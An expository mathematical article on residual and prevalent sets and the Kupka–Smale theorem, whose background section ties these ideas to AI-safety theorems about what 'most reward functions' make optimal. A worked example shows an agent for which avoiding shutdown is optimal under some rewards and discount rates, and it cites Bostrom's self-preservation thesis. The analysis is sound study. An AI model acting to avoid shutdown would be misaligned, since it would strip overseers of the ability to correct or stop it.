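# Residual sets, prevalence and claims about "most reward functions"

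## Background: spaces of systems, reward functions and optimal behaviour

A claim of typicality is a claim that most, or almost all, members of a collection share a property. If the collection is finite, we can check the claim by counting, as we can for the claim that most countries have a coastline. Counting is not enough for infinite collections. For example, infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1 lie below one half and infinitely many lie above it, and Georg Cantor's method of comparing infinite sets by pairing off their members gives both sets the same size as the full set of numbers between 0 and 1. Claims about "most" numbers, curves or goals therefore need another way of telling large sets from small ones, and there is more than one.

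Two bodies of theory depend on that choice. Mathematicians who study dynamical systems (things that change over time by a fixed rule) prove theorems about what "almost every" system does. Researchers in AI safety have proved theorems about what it would be optimal for an artificial agent to do under "most" goals, such as keeping its options open or avoiding shutdown. The meaning of "almost every" or "most" depends partly on the objects being counted, which are rules of motion in the first case and assignments of rewards in the second.

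### Systems as points in a space

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible conditions and a rule that leads from one condition to the next. A biologist who counts the fish in a lake every spring might model the count with a map f, a function that takes this year's number to next year's. The orbit of a starting point x is the sequence x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on. (Writers on power-seeking use "orbit" for something unrelated, the set of all rearrangements of a reward function.) The point x is a fixed point if f(x) = x, and a periodic point if its orbit returns to x. In continuous time, as with a swinging pendulum, the rule is a differential equation. Its solutions form a flow, which takes each condition to the one t seconds later.

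Smale's survey *Differentiable Dynamical Systems* (1967) starts with maps for two reasons. First, some differential equations have a cross-section, a surface that the moving point crosses again and again, and following the point from each crossing to the next gives a map of that surface. Second, and more important to Smale, the phenomena of differential equations already appear among maps in their simplest form. His maps are diffeomorphisms, which are smooth maps with smooth inverses, so one can run them backwards.

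To ask what almost every map does, we treat each map as a single point in a very large space. Two maps are close in this space when their values and derivatives are nearly the same everywhere. For example, the values of f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differ by more than 0.01, but the two maps are far apart because f has slope 1 everywhere while the slope of g varies between −9 and 11. Derivatives are included because the slope at a fixed point governs how nearby points move. If the slope is 0.5, their distance from the fixed point roughly halves at each step, and if it is 2, the distance roughly doubles.

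This space has infinitely many dimensions. Two numbers, the slope and the height at zero, specify a straight line, but no finite list of coefficients is enough to specify an arbitrary smooth map.

Results are stated for "almost every" map because statements about every map must also cover degenerate cases. Smale points out that for any nonempty closed set in the underlying space, some diffeomorphism has exactly that set as its fixed points. The extreme case is the identity map, which fixes every point. He wanted to exclude maps whose fixed points are not isolated from one another, and to justify this he needed a precise sense in which such maps are exceptional.

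### Open, dense and null sets

The usual ways of making "exceptional" precise start from three notions, and the interval from 0 to 1 is enough to illustrate them.

A set is open if, for every point in it, all points close enough to that point are also in the set. For example, the numbers strictly between 0.2 and 0.3 form an open set. If a property holds on an open set of maps, any map in that set keeps the property under a small enough change. This is desirable in a model of a physical system, because nobody knows the system's parameters exactly.

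A set is dense if it has members arbitrarily close to every point. The fractions are dense, because some fraction lies between any two different numbers.

A set of real numbers is null if, for every ε > 0, we can cover it with intervals of total length at most ε. Any single point is null. The set of all fractions is also null, though this is less obvious. If we list the fractions in a sequence and cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, the third with one of length ε/8 and so on, the total length is at most ε.

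An open and dense set may sound large, but it can have almost no length. The union of those little intervals is open, and it is dense because it contains every fraction. With ε = 0.01, it covers at most 1 per cent of the interval.

In n-dimensional space, volume replaces length, and Lebesgue measure is its rigorous version. Hunt, Sauer and Yorke (1992) note in *Prevalence* that "almost every" has a generally accepted meaning there: the exceptions form a null set, which is a set of measure zero. They list four properties of null sets that any wider notion of "negligible" should keep: a null set contains no nonempty open set, every subset of a null set is null, a countable union of null sets is null, and shifting a null set leaves it null. Volume has no usable equivalent in infinitely many dimensions, so mathematicians use two substitutes: residual sets, which they build from open dense sets,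 and prevalent sets, which Hunt and colleagues designed to behave like sets of full measure.

### Decision processes and reward functions

The theorems about goals use a much smaller setting, the finite Markov decision process, which models an agent acting repeatedly in an environment. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state and action, a list of probabilities for the next state. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, draws the process as a graph with states as nodes.

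A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent's return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. According to Murphy, setting γ below 1 keeps the infinite sum finite and gives earlier rewards more weight than later ones. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step.

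A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state. Sutton and Barto, in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, note that at least one optimal policy always exists, though there may be several. They also stress that optimality is an ideal. For example, backgammon has about 10^20 states, and solving it exactly would have taken thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time.

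Now take an agent whose operators want to switch it off. In the starting state it can comply, which leads to the state "off", or carry on, which leads to a crossroads. From the crossroads it can go to state A or state B. Off, A and B are terminal states: whatever the agent does there, it stays there. If it complies, its return is

r(start) + γ r(off) + γ² r(off) + … = r(start) + γ r(off)/(1 − γ).

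If it carries on and then picks the better of A and B, its return is

r(start) + γ r(crossroads) + γ² max(r(A), r(B))/(1 − γ).

The starting reward drops out of the comparison. After multiplying both sides by (1 − γ)/γ, one finds that complying is optimal exactly when

r(off) ≥ (1 − γ) r(crossroads) + γ max(r(A), r(B)).

Suppose the state off has reward 1, A has reward 1.2, and the other states have reward 0. At γ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 1.08 and the agent should carry on. At γ = 0.8 it is 0.96 and the agent should comply. So the optimal policy depends on both the reward function and the discount rate, and a claim about most reward functions needs to specify a discount rate or be proved for all of them.

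There are five states here, so a reward function is a list of five numbers, or a point in five-dimensional space. With n states, it is a point in n-dimensional space. For a given γ, the inequality above divides that space into two regions, one where complying is optimal and one where only carrying on is. The boundary between them, where the two options tie, is a null set. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use the same kind of setup in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They fix the states, actions and transitions, and ask which options are optimal as the reward function varies over the whole space.

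Turner and colleagues treat terminal states differently from the textbooks, and the difference affects any count of reward functions. In Murphy and in Sutton and Barto, a terminal state yields zero reward for ever. This convention handles tasks that end, and Sutton and Barto can still distinguish a win from a loss because they let rewards attach to the step that leads into the terminal state. Turner and colleagues attach rewards only to states and let a terminal state have any reward. An agent in their setting can therefore have being switched off as its highest goal, and the reward for "off" is one coordinate among others. If they had kept the zero convention in the example above, three of the five coordinates would be fixed at 0, and complying would be optimal whenever the crossroads had a reward of zero or less, whatever lay beyond it.

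### Bostrom's thesis

Interest in varying the reward function comes from a thesis in the philosophy of AI. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguishes an agent's final goals, which it pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with the final ones. His instrumental convergence thesis is that attaining some instrumental values would raise the chances of the agent's goal being realized "for a wide range of final ...", so these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His first example is self-preservation. An agent with a goal about the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own survival.

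"A wide range" of final goals could still be a small share of all final goals. In the sentence just before the thesis, Bostrom writes of objectives useful for "almost any final goal", which sounds much stronger. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a reading with a definite threshold. On his paraphrase, a goal is convergent if most final goals make it rational to pursue it, so that an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue it.

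### "Almost all" and "more than half"

These claims are easily confused in ordinary speech. Linguists standardly give "most" the same truth conditions as "more than half", but *Are Most and More Than Half Truth-Conditionally Equivalent?* (2022), an article in the *Journal of Semantics*, cites evidence that people sometimes take it to mean "significantly more than half". "Almost all" is even vaguer in conversation, where 95 per cent would usually be enough. In mathematics, it means all but a negligible set, so the claim is false if the exceptions have any positive volume.

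The two claims also combine differently. If finitely many statements each hold for almost all reward functions, then almost all reward functions satisfy all of them, because a finite union of null sets is null. Take reward functions on three states, A, B and C. Almost all of them give A and B different rewards, and the same is true of B and C and of A and C. Almost all therefore give the three states three different rewards. Statements that each hold for a majority may not hold together for any reward function, so each combination has to be checked. If ties are left out, the three rewards have six possible orders. A does not have the highest reward in four of them, and the same is true of B and of C, but no order satisfies all three statements because some state must have the highest reward.

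Claims about a bare majority also depend more on the choice of probabilities than claims about "almost every" case. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a 50 per cent chance of falling below one half. If the number is squared first, the chance is about 71 per cent. Both procedures assign probability zero to exactly the same sets, as does any other procedure that has a positive density over the whole interval. An "almost every" claim that holds under one of these procedures therefore holds under all of them, whereas a majority claim may not.

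In the shutdown example, both regions of the space of reward functions have infinite volume, so "more than half of the space" has no meaning without a rule for measuring shares. Tarsney restricts utilities to the range from 0 to 1, which makes the space a cube of finite volume, and then considers random draws from it. Turner and colleagues take one reward function at a time, permute its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the results favour each option. This gives every permutation equal weight. They acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some of these reward functions than others.

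## Residual sets and the Kupka–Smale theorem

Smale wanted a precise sense in which maps with non-isolated fixed points are exceptional. Ideally, the well-behaved maps would form an open dense set. But good behaviour often requires infinitely many conditions, such as one for each possible period of a periodic point, and the intersection of infinitely many open dense sets need not be open. For example, the numbers between 0 and 1 still form an open dense set after we remove one fraction, but removing all the fractions one by one leaves only the irrational numbers, which are dense but contain no interval.

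### Meagre and residual sets

A set is nowhere dense if every open ball contains a smaller open ball that contains no point of the set. The open ball of radius r around a point is the set of all points less than r away from it, so on a line it is an interval. A single point on a line is nowhere dense, and so is a smooth curve in a plane. The set of fractions is not, because it is dense.

A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, where "countably many" means we can list them. The fractions are meagre because we can list them and each one is nowhere dense. Hunt and colleagues trace the idea to René Baire, who introduced it in 1899 under the name "first category".

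A residual set is the complement of a meagre set. Equivalently, a set is residual if it contains an intersection of countably many open dense sets, because a set is nowhere dense exactly when its complement contains an open dense set. A property is generic if it holds on a residual set. For example, irrationality is a generic property of real numbers.

The definition alone does not guarantee that residual sets are large. Suppose the space consists only of the fractions. Removing any one fraction leaves an open dense set, and the intersection of all these sets is empty, so even the empty set is residual in this space. Baire's theorem rules out such cases when the space is complete, that is, when every sequence whose members eventually lie arbitrarily close to one another converges to a point of the space. The real numbers are complete, but the fractions are not, because 3, 3.1, 3.14, 3.141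 and so on converge to π, which is not a fraction.

**Baire's theorem.** In a complete metric space, the intersection of countably many open dense sets is dense.

To prove it, take open dense sets U₁, U₂, U₃, … and any ball B. We need a point of B that lies in every Uₙ. Since U₁ is dense, B contains a point of U₁. Since U₁ is open, there is a closed ball B₁ around that point, of radius at most 1/2, that lies inside both B and U₁. The interior of B₁ contains a point of U₂, so we can choose a closed ball B₂ inside both B₁ and U₂, of radius at most 1/4. Continuing in this way, we get a closed ball Bₙ of radius at most 1/2ⁿ for each n. From the nth ball on, all the centres lie in Bₙ, so they get arbitrarily close to one another and, because the space is complete, converge to a point x. Each Bₙ is closed, so it contains x. Therefore x lies in B and in every Uₙ.

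The construction works because the sets are open. Each step leaves a whole ball to choose from, so later choices can't undo earlier ones.

The intersection of countably many residual sets is also residual. Each set contains an intersection of countably many open dense sets, and countably many countable collections can be merged into one countable collection, so the intersection of all the residual sets contains an intersection of countably many open dense sets too. A mathematician can therefore prove that each of countably many properties is generic, one at a time, and conclude that a generic object has all of them. Majorities don't combine this way, since three properties can each hold for most objects without any object having all three. In a complete space, any two residual sets overlap, so a property and its negation can't both be generic.

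The list has to be countable. For every real number t, the numbers other than t form an open dense set, but no number belongs to all of these sets.

Mathematicians can use the theorem to prove that something exists. Hunt and colleagues cite Stefan Banach's proof that some continuous functions have no derivative anywhere. Banach showed that such functions form a residual set, so there must be some.

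### The statement of the theorem

Smale applied these methods to dynamics in *Stable manifolds for differential equations and diffeomorphisms* (1963). Ivan Kupka published an equivalent result the same year in *Contribution à la théorie des champs génériques*. Peixoto writes in *On an Approximation Theorem of Kupka and Smale* that Smale proved the theorem for diffeomorphisms first and then extended it to differential equations, while Kupka worked with differential equations directly.

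The maps act on a compact manifold M. A manifold is a space, such as a circle, a sphere or the surface of a doughnut, that looks like ordinary n-dimensional space near each point. M is compact, so every infinite sequence of points in M has a subsequence that converges in M. Diff^r(M) is the space of diffeomorphisms of M with r continuous derivatives, and two of them are close if their values and first r derivatives are close everywhere. Baire's theorem holds in this space, as Crovisier notes in *Perturbation de la dynamique de difféomorphismes en topologie C^1* (2009).

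**The Kupka–Smale theorem.** For every r ≥ 1, there is a residual set of maps in Diff^r(M) for which

1. every periodic point is hyperbolic, and
2. the stable manifold of any periodic point crosses the unstable manifold of any periodic point transversally, wherever the two meet.

Near a fixed point, a smooth map behaves almost like its derivative there, which is linear. In the simplest case, each eigenvalue of the derivative is a stretching factor along some direction, like the slope of a one-dimensional map. Complex eigenvalues describe rotation combined with stretching. The fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue has absolute value 1. For a point of period n, the same test applies to the map repeated n times.

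On a surface this leaves three kinds of periodic point. A sink has two eigenvalues of absolute value below 1 and attracts everything nearby. A source has two above 1 and repels everything nearby. A saddle has one of each, so points approach it along one curve and leave along another, like a hiker who comes down a ridge to a mountain pass and then goes down into a valley.

An eigenvalue of absolute value 1 does not determine how nearby points behave. The functions x − x³ and x + x³ both have slope 1 at 0, but the first moves nearby points towards 0 and the second moves them away.

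The stable manifold of a fixed point consists of all points whose orbits converge to it. The unstable manifold consists of the points that converge to the fixed point when we run the map backwards. A point of period n also has stable and unstable manifolds, because it is a fixed point of the map applied n times. For a saddle on a surface, both manifolds are smooth curves through the saddle. These curves can be infinitely long, and a stable curve can cross an unstable one repeatedly.

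Two curves on a surface cross transversally if they meet at a nonzero angle, like the strokes of an X, but not if they only touch, as a wheel touches a road. Nudging one stroke of the X moves the crossing slightly, while raising the wheel by any amount removes the contact. In higher dimensions, two manifolds meet transversally if the directions along them together span every direction at each meeting point. In three dimensions, a curve can pierce a surface transversally, but two curves can satisfy the condition only by not meeting at all.

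### How the proof works

Let H_N be the set of maps whose periodic points of period at most N are all hyperbolic. Smale shows that every H_N is open and dense.

He proves openness by contradiction. Suppose f is in H_N, but some sequence of maps outside H_N converges to f. Each of those maps has a non-hyperbolic periodic point of period at most N. Since M is compact and there are only N possible periods, we can pick a subsequence in which these points converge to some x and all have the same period p. Then f^p(x) = x. The derivatives of the p-th iterates at these points also converge, and each has an eigenvalue of absolute value 1, so the derivative of f^p at x has one too. This contradicts the assumption that f is in H_N.

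To prove density, we need to show that we can repair any map with an arbitrarily small change. Take f(x) = x + x² near zero. Its graph touches the line y = x at 0 without crossing it, so the fixed point there has slope 1. Now shift the graph by a small constant c. If c is positive, the fixed point disappears. If c is −0.0001, it splits into two fixed points at ±0.01, with slopes 1.02 and 0.98, and both are hyperbolic. Only c = 0 fails. For smooth maps in general, Sard's theorem shows that the shifts that fail form a null set, so there are good shifts as small as we like.

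Smale applies such shifts one period at a time. When he reaches period p, the shorter periodic orbits are already hyperbolic, and he doesn't change the map near them. He covers the rest of M with finitely many small patches and shifts the map on each in turn, using a bump function (a smooth function that equals 1 on the inner part of the patch and 0 outside it) so that the map doesn't change elsewhere. This removes the eigenvalue 1 at points of period p, so there are only finitely many such points. A further small adjustment near each one ensures that no eigenvalue has absolute value 1.

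For differential equations, where periods are lengths of time, Peixoto avoids the delicate analysis of repeated return maps. If τ is a lower bound for all the periods, he first repairs the closed orbits with periods between τ and 1.5τ, then those with periods up to 2τ, and so on in steps of 0.5τ. An orbit that goes around twice near one he is repairing takes about 2τ or longer, so it can't interfere with the first step. A similar argument covers the later steps.

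Transversality needs one more step, because nobody can test an infinitely long curve all at once. Smale takes a compact piece of each stable and unstable manifold around its periodic point. He lengthens the unstable pieces by applying the map k times, and the stable ones by applying its inverse k times. He requires transversal crossings only between these lengthened pieces, and only for periods up to N. For each pair of whole numbers N and k, the maps that meet this requirement form an open dense set. The set is dense because, if two pieces touch without crossing, a small change to the map in a region that the relevant orbits pass through can push one piece across the other or away from it. As k grows, the pieces eventually reach every point of each manifold. There are countably many pairs (N, k), so the maps that meet the requirement for every pair form a residual set.

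When a proof perturbs a system infinitely many times, a later perturbation might undo what an earlier one fixed. Broer and Tangerman (1986), in *From a differentiable to a real analytic perturbation theory*, discuss this problem for real analytic systems, whose formulas are given locally by convergent power series. The problem looks especially serious there because an analytic system can't be changed in one region and left alone elsewhere. Their answer is that each stage takes place inside an open dense set, and by Baire's theorem the intersection of these sets is still dense. They take the perturbations from the smooth case and use the heat equation to make them analytic.

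### Why the set need not be open

Rotations of a circle show that a map satisfying the theorem's conditions can be very close to one that doesn't. On a circle of circumference 1, rotation by √2 − 1 (about 0.41421) has no periodic points, because the number is irrational, so it satisfies both conditions trivially. Under rotation by 12/29 (about 0.41379), every point returns after 29 steps and the return map has slope 1 everywhere, so every point is periodic and none is hyperbolic. Both rotations have slope 1 everywhere and differ only in angle, by about 0.0004. Rotation by 29/70 is even closer to the first and also fails, because every point has period 70 and none is hyperbolic.

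For any N, the irrational rotation has a neighbourhood of maps with no periodic points of period N or less. This neighbourhood must shrink as N grows, and only some of the maps near the rotation have no periodic points at all.

On manifolds of two or more dimensions, this can affect whole regions of the space, not just a few special maps. Sheldon Newhouse discovered open sets of diffeomorphisms, called Newhouse domains, in which maps with a tangency between the stable and unstable manifolds of the same periodic orbit are dense. Kaloshin (1999), in *Generic diffeomorphisms with superexponential growth of number of periodic orbits*, proved for 2 ≤ r < ∞ that such a domain also has a dense set of maps with a curve of periodic points. A point on such a curve can't be hyperbolic, because the return map neither stretches nor contracts along the curve. So although the Kupka–Smale maps are dense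 in the domain, they contain no open subset of it.

*A quantitative version of the Kupka-Smale theorem* (1985) shows that every map with at least three continuous derivatives has another map near it with a guaranteed margin of hyperbolicity at every period, though the margin falls towards zero as the period grows. But Kaloshin and Hunt point out in *A stretched exponential bound on the rate of growth* that no general lower bound on the margin, however fast it decays, holds for generic maps.

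The result is stronger in some low-dimensional cases. Smale remarks that on the two-dimensional sphere, the differential equations that satisfy both conditions form an open dense set, and each has only finitely many closed orbits.

### Consequences for convergence and stability

The theorem is useful for studying whether a process settles down. If a map satisfies the Kupka–Smale conditions, each of its attracting periodic orbits is hyperbolic and therefore survives any sufficiently small change to the map. For example, f(x) = 0.5x pulls every point towards 0. Changing it to 0.5x + 0.01 moves the attracting point to 0.02 and leaves the slope at 0.5. For differential equations, Peixoto proves more generally that a hyperbolic closed orbit persists under small changes, remains hyperbolic and moves continuously.

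Non-hyperbolic attractors are more fragile. The map x − x³ also pulls nearby points towards 0, but adding 0.0001x to it makes 0 repelling and creates two attracting points at ±0.01. Convergence is also slower. Starting from 0.5, the map 0.5x gets within 0.01 of 0 in 6 steps, while x − x³ takes about 5,000.

However, the permitted size of the change depends on the orbit. A map can have infinitely many attracting orbits, and then there may be no single size that works for all of them. In *Diffeomorphisms with infinitely many sinks*, Newhouse also shows that if the stable and unstable manifolds of a saddle orbit touch, and contraction at the saddle outweighs expansion, an arbitrarily small change can create a new attracting orbit, or sink, near the point of contact. The theorem also doesn't imply that most orbits converge to a periodic one, since none do under the irrational rotation.

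A Kupka–Smale map has only finitely many periodic points of each period, but this is a weak limit. Kaloshin shows that for any sequence of numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, …, however fast it grows, a generic map in a Newhouse domain has more than aₙ isolated points of period n for infinitely many n.

The theorem also does not give structural stability, the property that had motivated Smale. A map f is structurally stable if every map close enough to it is equivalent to it, meaning the same up to a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse. Peixoto had shown that structurally stable differential equations are dense on surfaces, but his result did not apply in three or more dimensions, and in 1963 Smale called the question of density there a "fundamental and difficult problem". For diffeomorphisms, the existence of Newhouse domains rules out density already in dimension two. Any map f in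 such a domain can be approximated arbitrarily closely by a Kupka–Smale map, which has finitely many points of each period, and also by a map with a whole curve of periodic points. A change of coordinates pairs up the periodic points of the two maps it relates, so f can't be equivalent to both.

Finally, the theorem is not a statement about probability. Kaloshin notes that a residual set can have measure zero even in finite dimensions, so the claim that "almost every" diffeomorphism is Kupka–Smale required a separate proof, which he gave using a form of prevalence.

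### What residuality depends on

Residual sets are defined using only open sets, dense sets and countable intersections. A continuous map with a continuous inverse takes open sets to open sets and dense sets to dense sets, so it takes residual sets to residual sets. In particular, a smooth change of coordinates on M can't affect which properties of maps are generic.

Many changes of metric are harmless for the same reason. *On generic G-prevalent properties of C^r diffeomorphisms of S^1* (Lopes and Oliveira, 2018) defines the distance between two maps of the circle as the sum of the largest difference in their values, the largest difference in their first derivatives, and so on up to the r-th derivatives. Using only the greatest of these numbers instead of their sum would change distances by at most a factor of r + 1, so the open sets, and therefore the residual sets, would stay the same.

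If we ignore derivatives altogether, even the empty set can be residual. Take the diffeomorphisms of the circle with one continuous derivative, with two of them close whenever their values are close. For each n, the maps whose slope exceeds n somewhere form an open set, which is dense because adding a short steep section barely changes a map's values. No map belongs to all of these sets, since every map has a largest slope. The empty set is therefore residual, as it is in the space of fractions, and every property is generic, even one that no map has.

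The number of derivatives also matters when both spaces are well behaved. This is why *Perturbation de la dynamique de difféomorphismes en topologie C^1* defines "generic" separately for each r. Within Diff¹(M), the maps with a continuous second derivative form a meagre set, so a property could be generic in Diff¹(M) and fail for all of them. The Kupka–Smale theorem avoids this difficulty because it holds for each r.

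On a non-compact manifold, one must also choose what it means for two differential equations to be close. Peixoto considers an equation on the plane with infinitely many hyperbolic equilibria, which get closer to being non-hyperbolic as they go to infinity. If "close" means uniformly close over the whole plane, equations arbitrarily close to this one can lack some of those equilibria. He rejects this uniform topology as "no good" for generic properties and uses one due to Hassler Whitney, in which the permitted difference between two equations can shrink towards infinity as fast as one likes. No metric produces Whitney's topology on a non-compact manifold, but Baire's theorem still holds in it, and Peixoto proves the Kupka–Smale theorem there in the same form.

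## Prevalence: a measure-like notion for infinite-dimensional spaces

To say that "almost every" map is Kupka–Smale, we need a notion of measure zero for sets of maps. Hunt and colleagues wanted one that keeps all four properties they had listed for null sets, including the fourth, that every translate of a null set is null. (A translate of S is the set S + v formed by adding a fixed vector v to every member of S.) We cannot get such a notion by extending volume to function spaces, because an infinite-dimensional ball contains infinitely many disjoint smaller balls of equal size.

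### Why there is no volume

A disc of radius 1 can contain at most 16 disjoint discs of radius 1/4, since each has a sixteenth of its area. In n dimensions the limit is 4ⁿ balls, but in infinitely many dimensions there is no limit. For example, let ℓ² be the space of infinite sequences of real numbers whose squares have a finite sum, with distances given by Pythagoras's theorem, and let e₁ = (1, 0, 0, …), e₂ = (0, 1, 0, …) and so on. The points e₁/2, e₂/2, … are all at distance 0.5 from the origin and about 0.71 from one another, so the balls of radius 1/4 around them are disjoint and fit inside the unit ball. A similar construction works in every infinite-dimensional Banach space, which is a complete vector space in which every vector has a length.

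A measure is translation-invariant if shifting a set never changes its measure. On an infinite-dimensional Banach space that is separable, meaning that it has a countable dense subset, such a measure either is zero everywhere or gives every ball infinite measure. To show this, Hunt and colleagues suppose that some ball of radius ε has finite measure. The ball contains infinitely many disjoint balls of radius ε/4. These are translates of one another, so they have equal measure, and because the total is finite, each must have measure zero. Since the space is separable, countably many balls of radius ε/4 cover it, so the whole space has measure zero.

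The fourth property requires only that shifting a set of measure zero leaves its measure at zero, which is weaker than translation invariance. The bell curve on the real line, for example, has this property but is not translation-invariant. Hunt and colleagues cite a theorem that, in an infinite-dimensional Banach space, every measure with this property is either zero everywhere or so large that we can't divide the space into countably many pieces of finite measure.

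Wiener measure, for example, is not translation-invariant. It is the probability distribution of a Brownian path, a continuous random curve that models the position of a particle jostled by molecules. The path starts at 0, so the set of continuous functions with f(0) = 0 has probability one. Adding the constant 1 to every function in this set gives a set of probability zero.

### Shy and prevalent sets

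Hunt and colleagues therefore gave up on a single measure for the whole space. Let V be a vector space with a complete metric, and let S be a Borel set in V, which is a set we can build from open sets using complements and countable unions. A measure μ is transverse to S if

1. some compact set has positive, finite μ-measure, and
2. μ(S + v) = 0 for every v in V.

A Borel set is shy if some measure is transverse to it. Any subset of a shy Borel set is also shy, and the complement of a shy set is prevalent. We can always choose the transverse measure to be a probability measure with compact support, meaning that some compact set has probability one.

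Ott and Yorke (2005), in their survey *Prevalence*, suggest thinking of μ as the distribution of a random perturbation. A Borel set E is prevalent if there is a random vector u such that, for every starting point x, the point x + u lies in E with probability one. The distribution of u may depend on E but not on x. For example, to show that a circle in the plane is shy, let u be a uniformly random point on a horizontal segment. For every x, the shifted segment meets the circle in at most two points, so x + u lies on the circle with probability zero. A constant u would not work, because for some x the point x + u would lie on the circle with certainty.

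The idea dates from 1972, twenty years before Hunt and colleagues found it independently. A Haar measure extends ordinary volume to a group, but *Haar null and Haar meager sets* (Elekes and Nagy, 2016) explains that only locally compact groups have one, which excludes infinite-dimensional Banach spaces. *On sets of Haar measure zero in abelian polish groups* (Christensen, 1972) showed that the null sets can still be defined without the measure, in commutative groups that have a complete, separable metric. Hunt and colleagues acknowledged in an addendum that Christensen's "Haar zero sets" are the same as their shy sets in separable spaces. John Milnor suggested the word "shy".

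Subsets and translates of shy sets are shy by definition. A shy set S also has no interior, because we can make the perturbation as small as we like. Finitely many small balls cover the compact support of μ, so at least one has positive probability, and we can restrict μ to that ball and translate it to the origin. If S contained an open ball, a small enough perturbation from its centre would always land in S, so S would not be shy.

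A countable union of shy sets is also shy. For two shy Borel sets S and T, there are random perturbations u and w such that, for every starting point x, x + u is outside S with probability one and x + w is outside T with probability one. If we draw u and w independently, x + w + u is outside S with probability one, because x + w is just another starting point for u. By the same argument with the roles exchanged, it is also outside T with probability one. For infinitely many sets, we choose the nth perturbation so that it moves points by at most 1/2ⁿ. The sum of the perturbations then converges because the space is complete, and adding it to x gives a point that is outside every set with probability one.

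In n-dimensional space, shy sets are exactly the null sets. If S is null, a uniformly random perturbation from the unit ball avoids every translate of S. For the converse, let λ be Lebesgue measure and let μ be a probability measure transverse to a Borel set S. Tonelli's theorem allows us to change the order of integration:

∫ μ(S − y) dλ(y) = ∫ λ(S − x) dμ(x).

The left-hand side is zero because μ gives measure zero to every translate of S. On the right, λ(S − x) = λ(S) for every x, and μ has total measure 1, so the integral is λ(S). Hence λ(S) = 0. Residuality does not match Lebesgue measure in this way, since a residual set can have measure zero even on a line.

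### Proofs by probe

In practice, the perturbation often comes from a finite-dimensional subspace P of V. Hunt and colleagues call P a probe for a property if, for every x in V, the property holds at x + p for Lebesgue-almost every p in P. (Strictly, the set of points where the property holds must contain a Borel set that meets this condition.) A property with a probe is prevalent, because we can draw p uniformly from the unit ball of P.

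**Claim.** Almost every integrable function f on the interval from 0 to 1 has a non-zero integral.

The space here is L¹, the functions whose absolute value has a finite integral, and the distance between f and g is the integral of |f − g|. Let S be the set of functions with integral zero. Functions that are close in L¹ have nearly equal integrals, so S is closed and therefore Borel. Let P be the one-dimensional space of constant functions. For any f in L¹ and any constant c, the integral of f + c is c + ∫f, which is zero only when c = −∫f. A single number has length zero, so f + c lies outside S for almost every c. This holds for every f in L¹, so P is a probe and S is shy.

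For example, f(x) = x has integral 0.5, so x − 0.5 is the only function of the form x + c in S. Constant functions are smooth, so the same probe proves the claim for continuous functions and for functions with any number of continuous derivatives.

A one-dimensional probe is not always enough. Hunt and colleagues consider the claim that almost every continuous function on [0, 1] is nowhere differentiable. Suppose the multiples of some continuous function g formed a probe, and let f(x) = −x g(x). Then f + cg is the function (c − x) g(x), which has derivative −g(c) at x = c. So f + cg is differentiable somewhere for every c between 0 and 1, and g fails as a probe. Hunt proved the claim with a two-dimensional probe.

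Brownian motion also works as the perturbation, and Elekes and Nagy reproduce a proof along these lines by Holický and Zajíček. Let g be any continuous function and B a random Brownian path. If g + B has a derivative at some point, then for some whole number k and all large n, it changes by less than 4k/n over each of three neighbouring intervals of length 1/n. The change in B over one such interval is normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√n, so the chance that g + B changes by less than 4k/n there is at most about 3.2k/√n. The changes in B over the three intervals are independent, so the chance for all three is at most about 33k³/n^1.5. The three intervals can start in about n places, so the total chance is at most about 33k³/√n, which tends to zero as n grows.

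The bound does not depend on g, and the proof needs this. It isn't enough for the exceptional functions to have Wiener measure zero, since a set can have probability zero while some translate of it does not.

### Periodic points of almost every map

Hunt and colleagues also proved a prevalent version of the first half of the Kupka–Smale theorem. For any k ≥ 1, almost every map from n-dimensional space to itself with k continuous derivatives has only hyperbolic periodic points. Their probe for points of period p is the space of polynomial maps of degree at most 2p − 1.

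For fixed points in one dimension, these are the functions a + bx, and a short argument shows that they work. Given f, we need to show that for almost every pair (a, b), the map f(x) + a + bx has no fixed point with slope 1 or −1. The slope at x is f′(x) + b, so slope 1 requires f′(x) = 1 − b. The sets of x that satisfy this for different values of b are disjoint, and at most countably many disjoint closed sets on a line can have positive length. So for all but countably many b, the set of suitable x has length zero. Such an x is a fixed point only if

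a = x − f(x) − bx.

The right-hand side is a continuously differentiable function of x, so it maps sets of length zero to sets of length zero. Thus, for all but countably many b, almost every a avoids fixed points of slope 1. The same argument works for slope −1, so the bad pairs (a, b) have area zero.

Longer periods need perturbations with more parameters. The slope of the return map at a point of period p is the product of the slopes along its orbit, so the perturbation must be able to adjust the map's value and slope independently at p points. A polynomial of degree 2p − 1 in one variable can meet these 2p conditions because it has 2p coefficients. Hunt and colleagues show that this degree is also enough in higher dimensions. There, the derivative is a matrix, and the bad matrices are those with an eigenvalue of absolute value 1. Multiplying an n × n matrix by a positive number t multiplies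 its eigenvalues by t. Each ray from the zero matrix therefore contains at most n bad matrices, so together they form a null set.

Each period has its own probe, whose dimension grows with the period. The result then holds for all periods at once because a countable union of shy sets is shy.

This result covers hyperbolicity but not the transversality of stable and unstable manifolds, and it concerns maps of n-dimensional space rather than diffeomorphisms of a compact manifold. Kaloshin extended it to the whole Kupka–Smale theorem on compact manifolds, which required a different definition of prevalence.

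### Spaces of maps that cannot be added

Hunt and colleagues' definition depends on adding a perturbation to a map. This works if the map's values are vectors, but not for maps from a sphere to itself, because adding the positions of two points on the sphere as vectors in three-dimensional space usually gives a point off the sphere. Their paper leaves open how to handle manifolds.

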